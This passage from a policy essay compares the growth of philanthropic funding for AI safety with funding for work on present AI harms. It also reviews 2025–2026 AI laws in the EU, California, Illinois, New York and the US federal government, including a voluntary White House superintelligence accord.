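Funding for AI safety has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million that August, more than in all of 2025.

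Other donors have grown too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Another funder, Macroscopic, planned to give $100 million in 2026. Adding such figures together may count a grant twice, because an adviser and the donor it advises may both report it.

Grant counts can also be misleading. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's fund for advanced AI lists 184 grants in 2025 and only 46 so far in 2026, but the money committed was rising steeply. The public list may be incomplete, and a few of the new grants may be very large.

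No comparable yearly series exists for work on present harms. The closest recent figure is the $500 million over five years that ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged in October 2025 to a programme called Humanity AI. The programme covers democracy, education, work, culture and security. The pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025.

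The comparison is very rough. Coefficient Giving's figure records one funder's commitments, while Humanity AI's is a joint pledge. Humanity AI includes projects that have little to do with harm, and Coefficient Giving pays for some security work that would be useful against ordinary criminals. Neither figure includes spending by universities, which pay many of the people who study discrimination, or by companies on their own safety teams. Spending figures also don't show what the money achieved. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy or explainability.

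Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown much faster than any known funding for work on present harms, so the critics are probably right that the balance has shifted, and better records are unlikely to show otherwise. But the new money may not have been diverted from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and its spending on biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Without its concern about advanced AI, it might well have put more of the money into those causes than into work on biased hiring.

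Researchers may be harder to replace than funding. If safety groups start paying much higher salaries, a young researcher who would have audited welfare algorithms may choose to study deceptive models instead, even though no foundation has cut a grant. Hiring records, unlike grant totals, could show how often this happens.

### Laws passed and postponed

Critics had some reason to worry about policy in 2023. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with the remaining issues.

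What matters more is whether governments then did so. The main measures of 2025 and 2026 were in these positions by December 2026:

| Measure | Main concern | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Copyright and transparency; severe risks from the most powerful models | Applied from August 2025, with powers to enforce them from August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Decisions about jobs, benefits, credit and similar matters | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
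| EU ban on "nudification" tools | Sexual images of real people | In force from December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | In force from January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that act as companions | In force from January 2026 |
| Illinois employment law | Discrimination by AI in hiring and at work | In force from January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
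| White House accord | Superintelligence | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

The European Union comes closest to what the critics fear. Its duties for high-risk uses would cover systems like Amsterdam's welfare check and a biased hiring program. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, the same month the European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, but an amending law postponed them a few days beforehand. It looks as if lawmakers dealt with advanced models first and delayed protections for job applicants.

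The Commission gave a different reason when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and some countries hadn't yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to make compliance cheaper. The rules for general-purpose models were further along, because companies had had a code of practice to follow since July 2025. Those rules also address concerns other than catastrophe, since every developer they cover must have a copyright policy. The law that postponed protection for job applicants also added the ban on nudification tools, whose harm had become notorious that winter because of Grok.

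The official reason may be incomplete. The Commission has a limited staff, and if the people who negotiated the code for advanced models were also supposed to prepare guidance on hiring and welfare systems, one task may have delayed the other. This would be the kind of competition the critics describe. Showing it would require staff records or internal plans, because slow standards bodies and pressure from business could explain the dates equally well.

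American states have acted on both kinds of harm. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. SB 243, which California passed in the same session and which took effect on the same day, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

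In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a Californian bill on present harms that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that it would force businesses to send notices about even harmless tools. Companies make similar complaints about the burden of rules on catastrophic risk.

Illinois gave priority to present harms. Its employment law forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and in 2025 the state barred companies from offering therapy by AI alone. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, concerns the most powerful models. People can support either law without believing in superintelligence, because a far less capable system could help someone attack a power grid.

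The American federal government has weakened protection against present harms more openly than any state. HaystackID's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* describes two presidential orders whose stated aim was American leadership in AI. The first, in January 2025, withdrew earlier directives on AI in favour of deregulation. The second, that December, was meant to limit the states' power to make their own rules, and it singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that the law might force models to give false answers.

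Fear of superintelligence can't explain these orders, because a government that feared it would hardly begin by removing rules on AI. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had dealt with both bias and dangerous capabilities. Revoking it removed protections against both and put him at odds with people worried about discrimination as well as people worried about extinction.

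The White House accord on superintelligence gives the critics a better example. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it in September 2026, after weeks of news about extinction. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but has no legal force. This is very close to the critics' prediction that executives would warn of a future danger and then agree to supervise themselves.

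But an empty promise about superintelligence harms job applicants only if it replaced something that would have helped them. Trump had already been trying to restrict state laws for nine months, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord is better evidence that talk of superintelligence can produce weak rules on superintelligence than that it weakens other rules, unless Congress dropped a bill on discrimination, privacy or workers' rights because the accord seemed to be enough.
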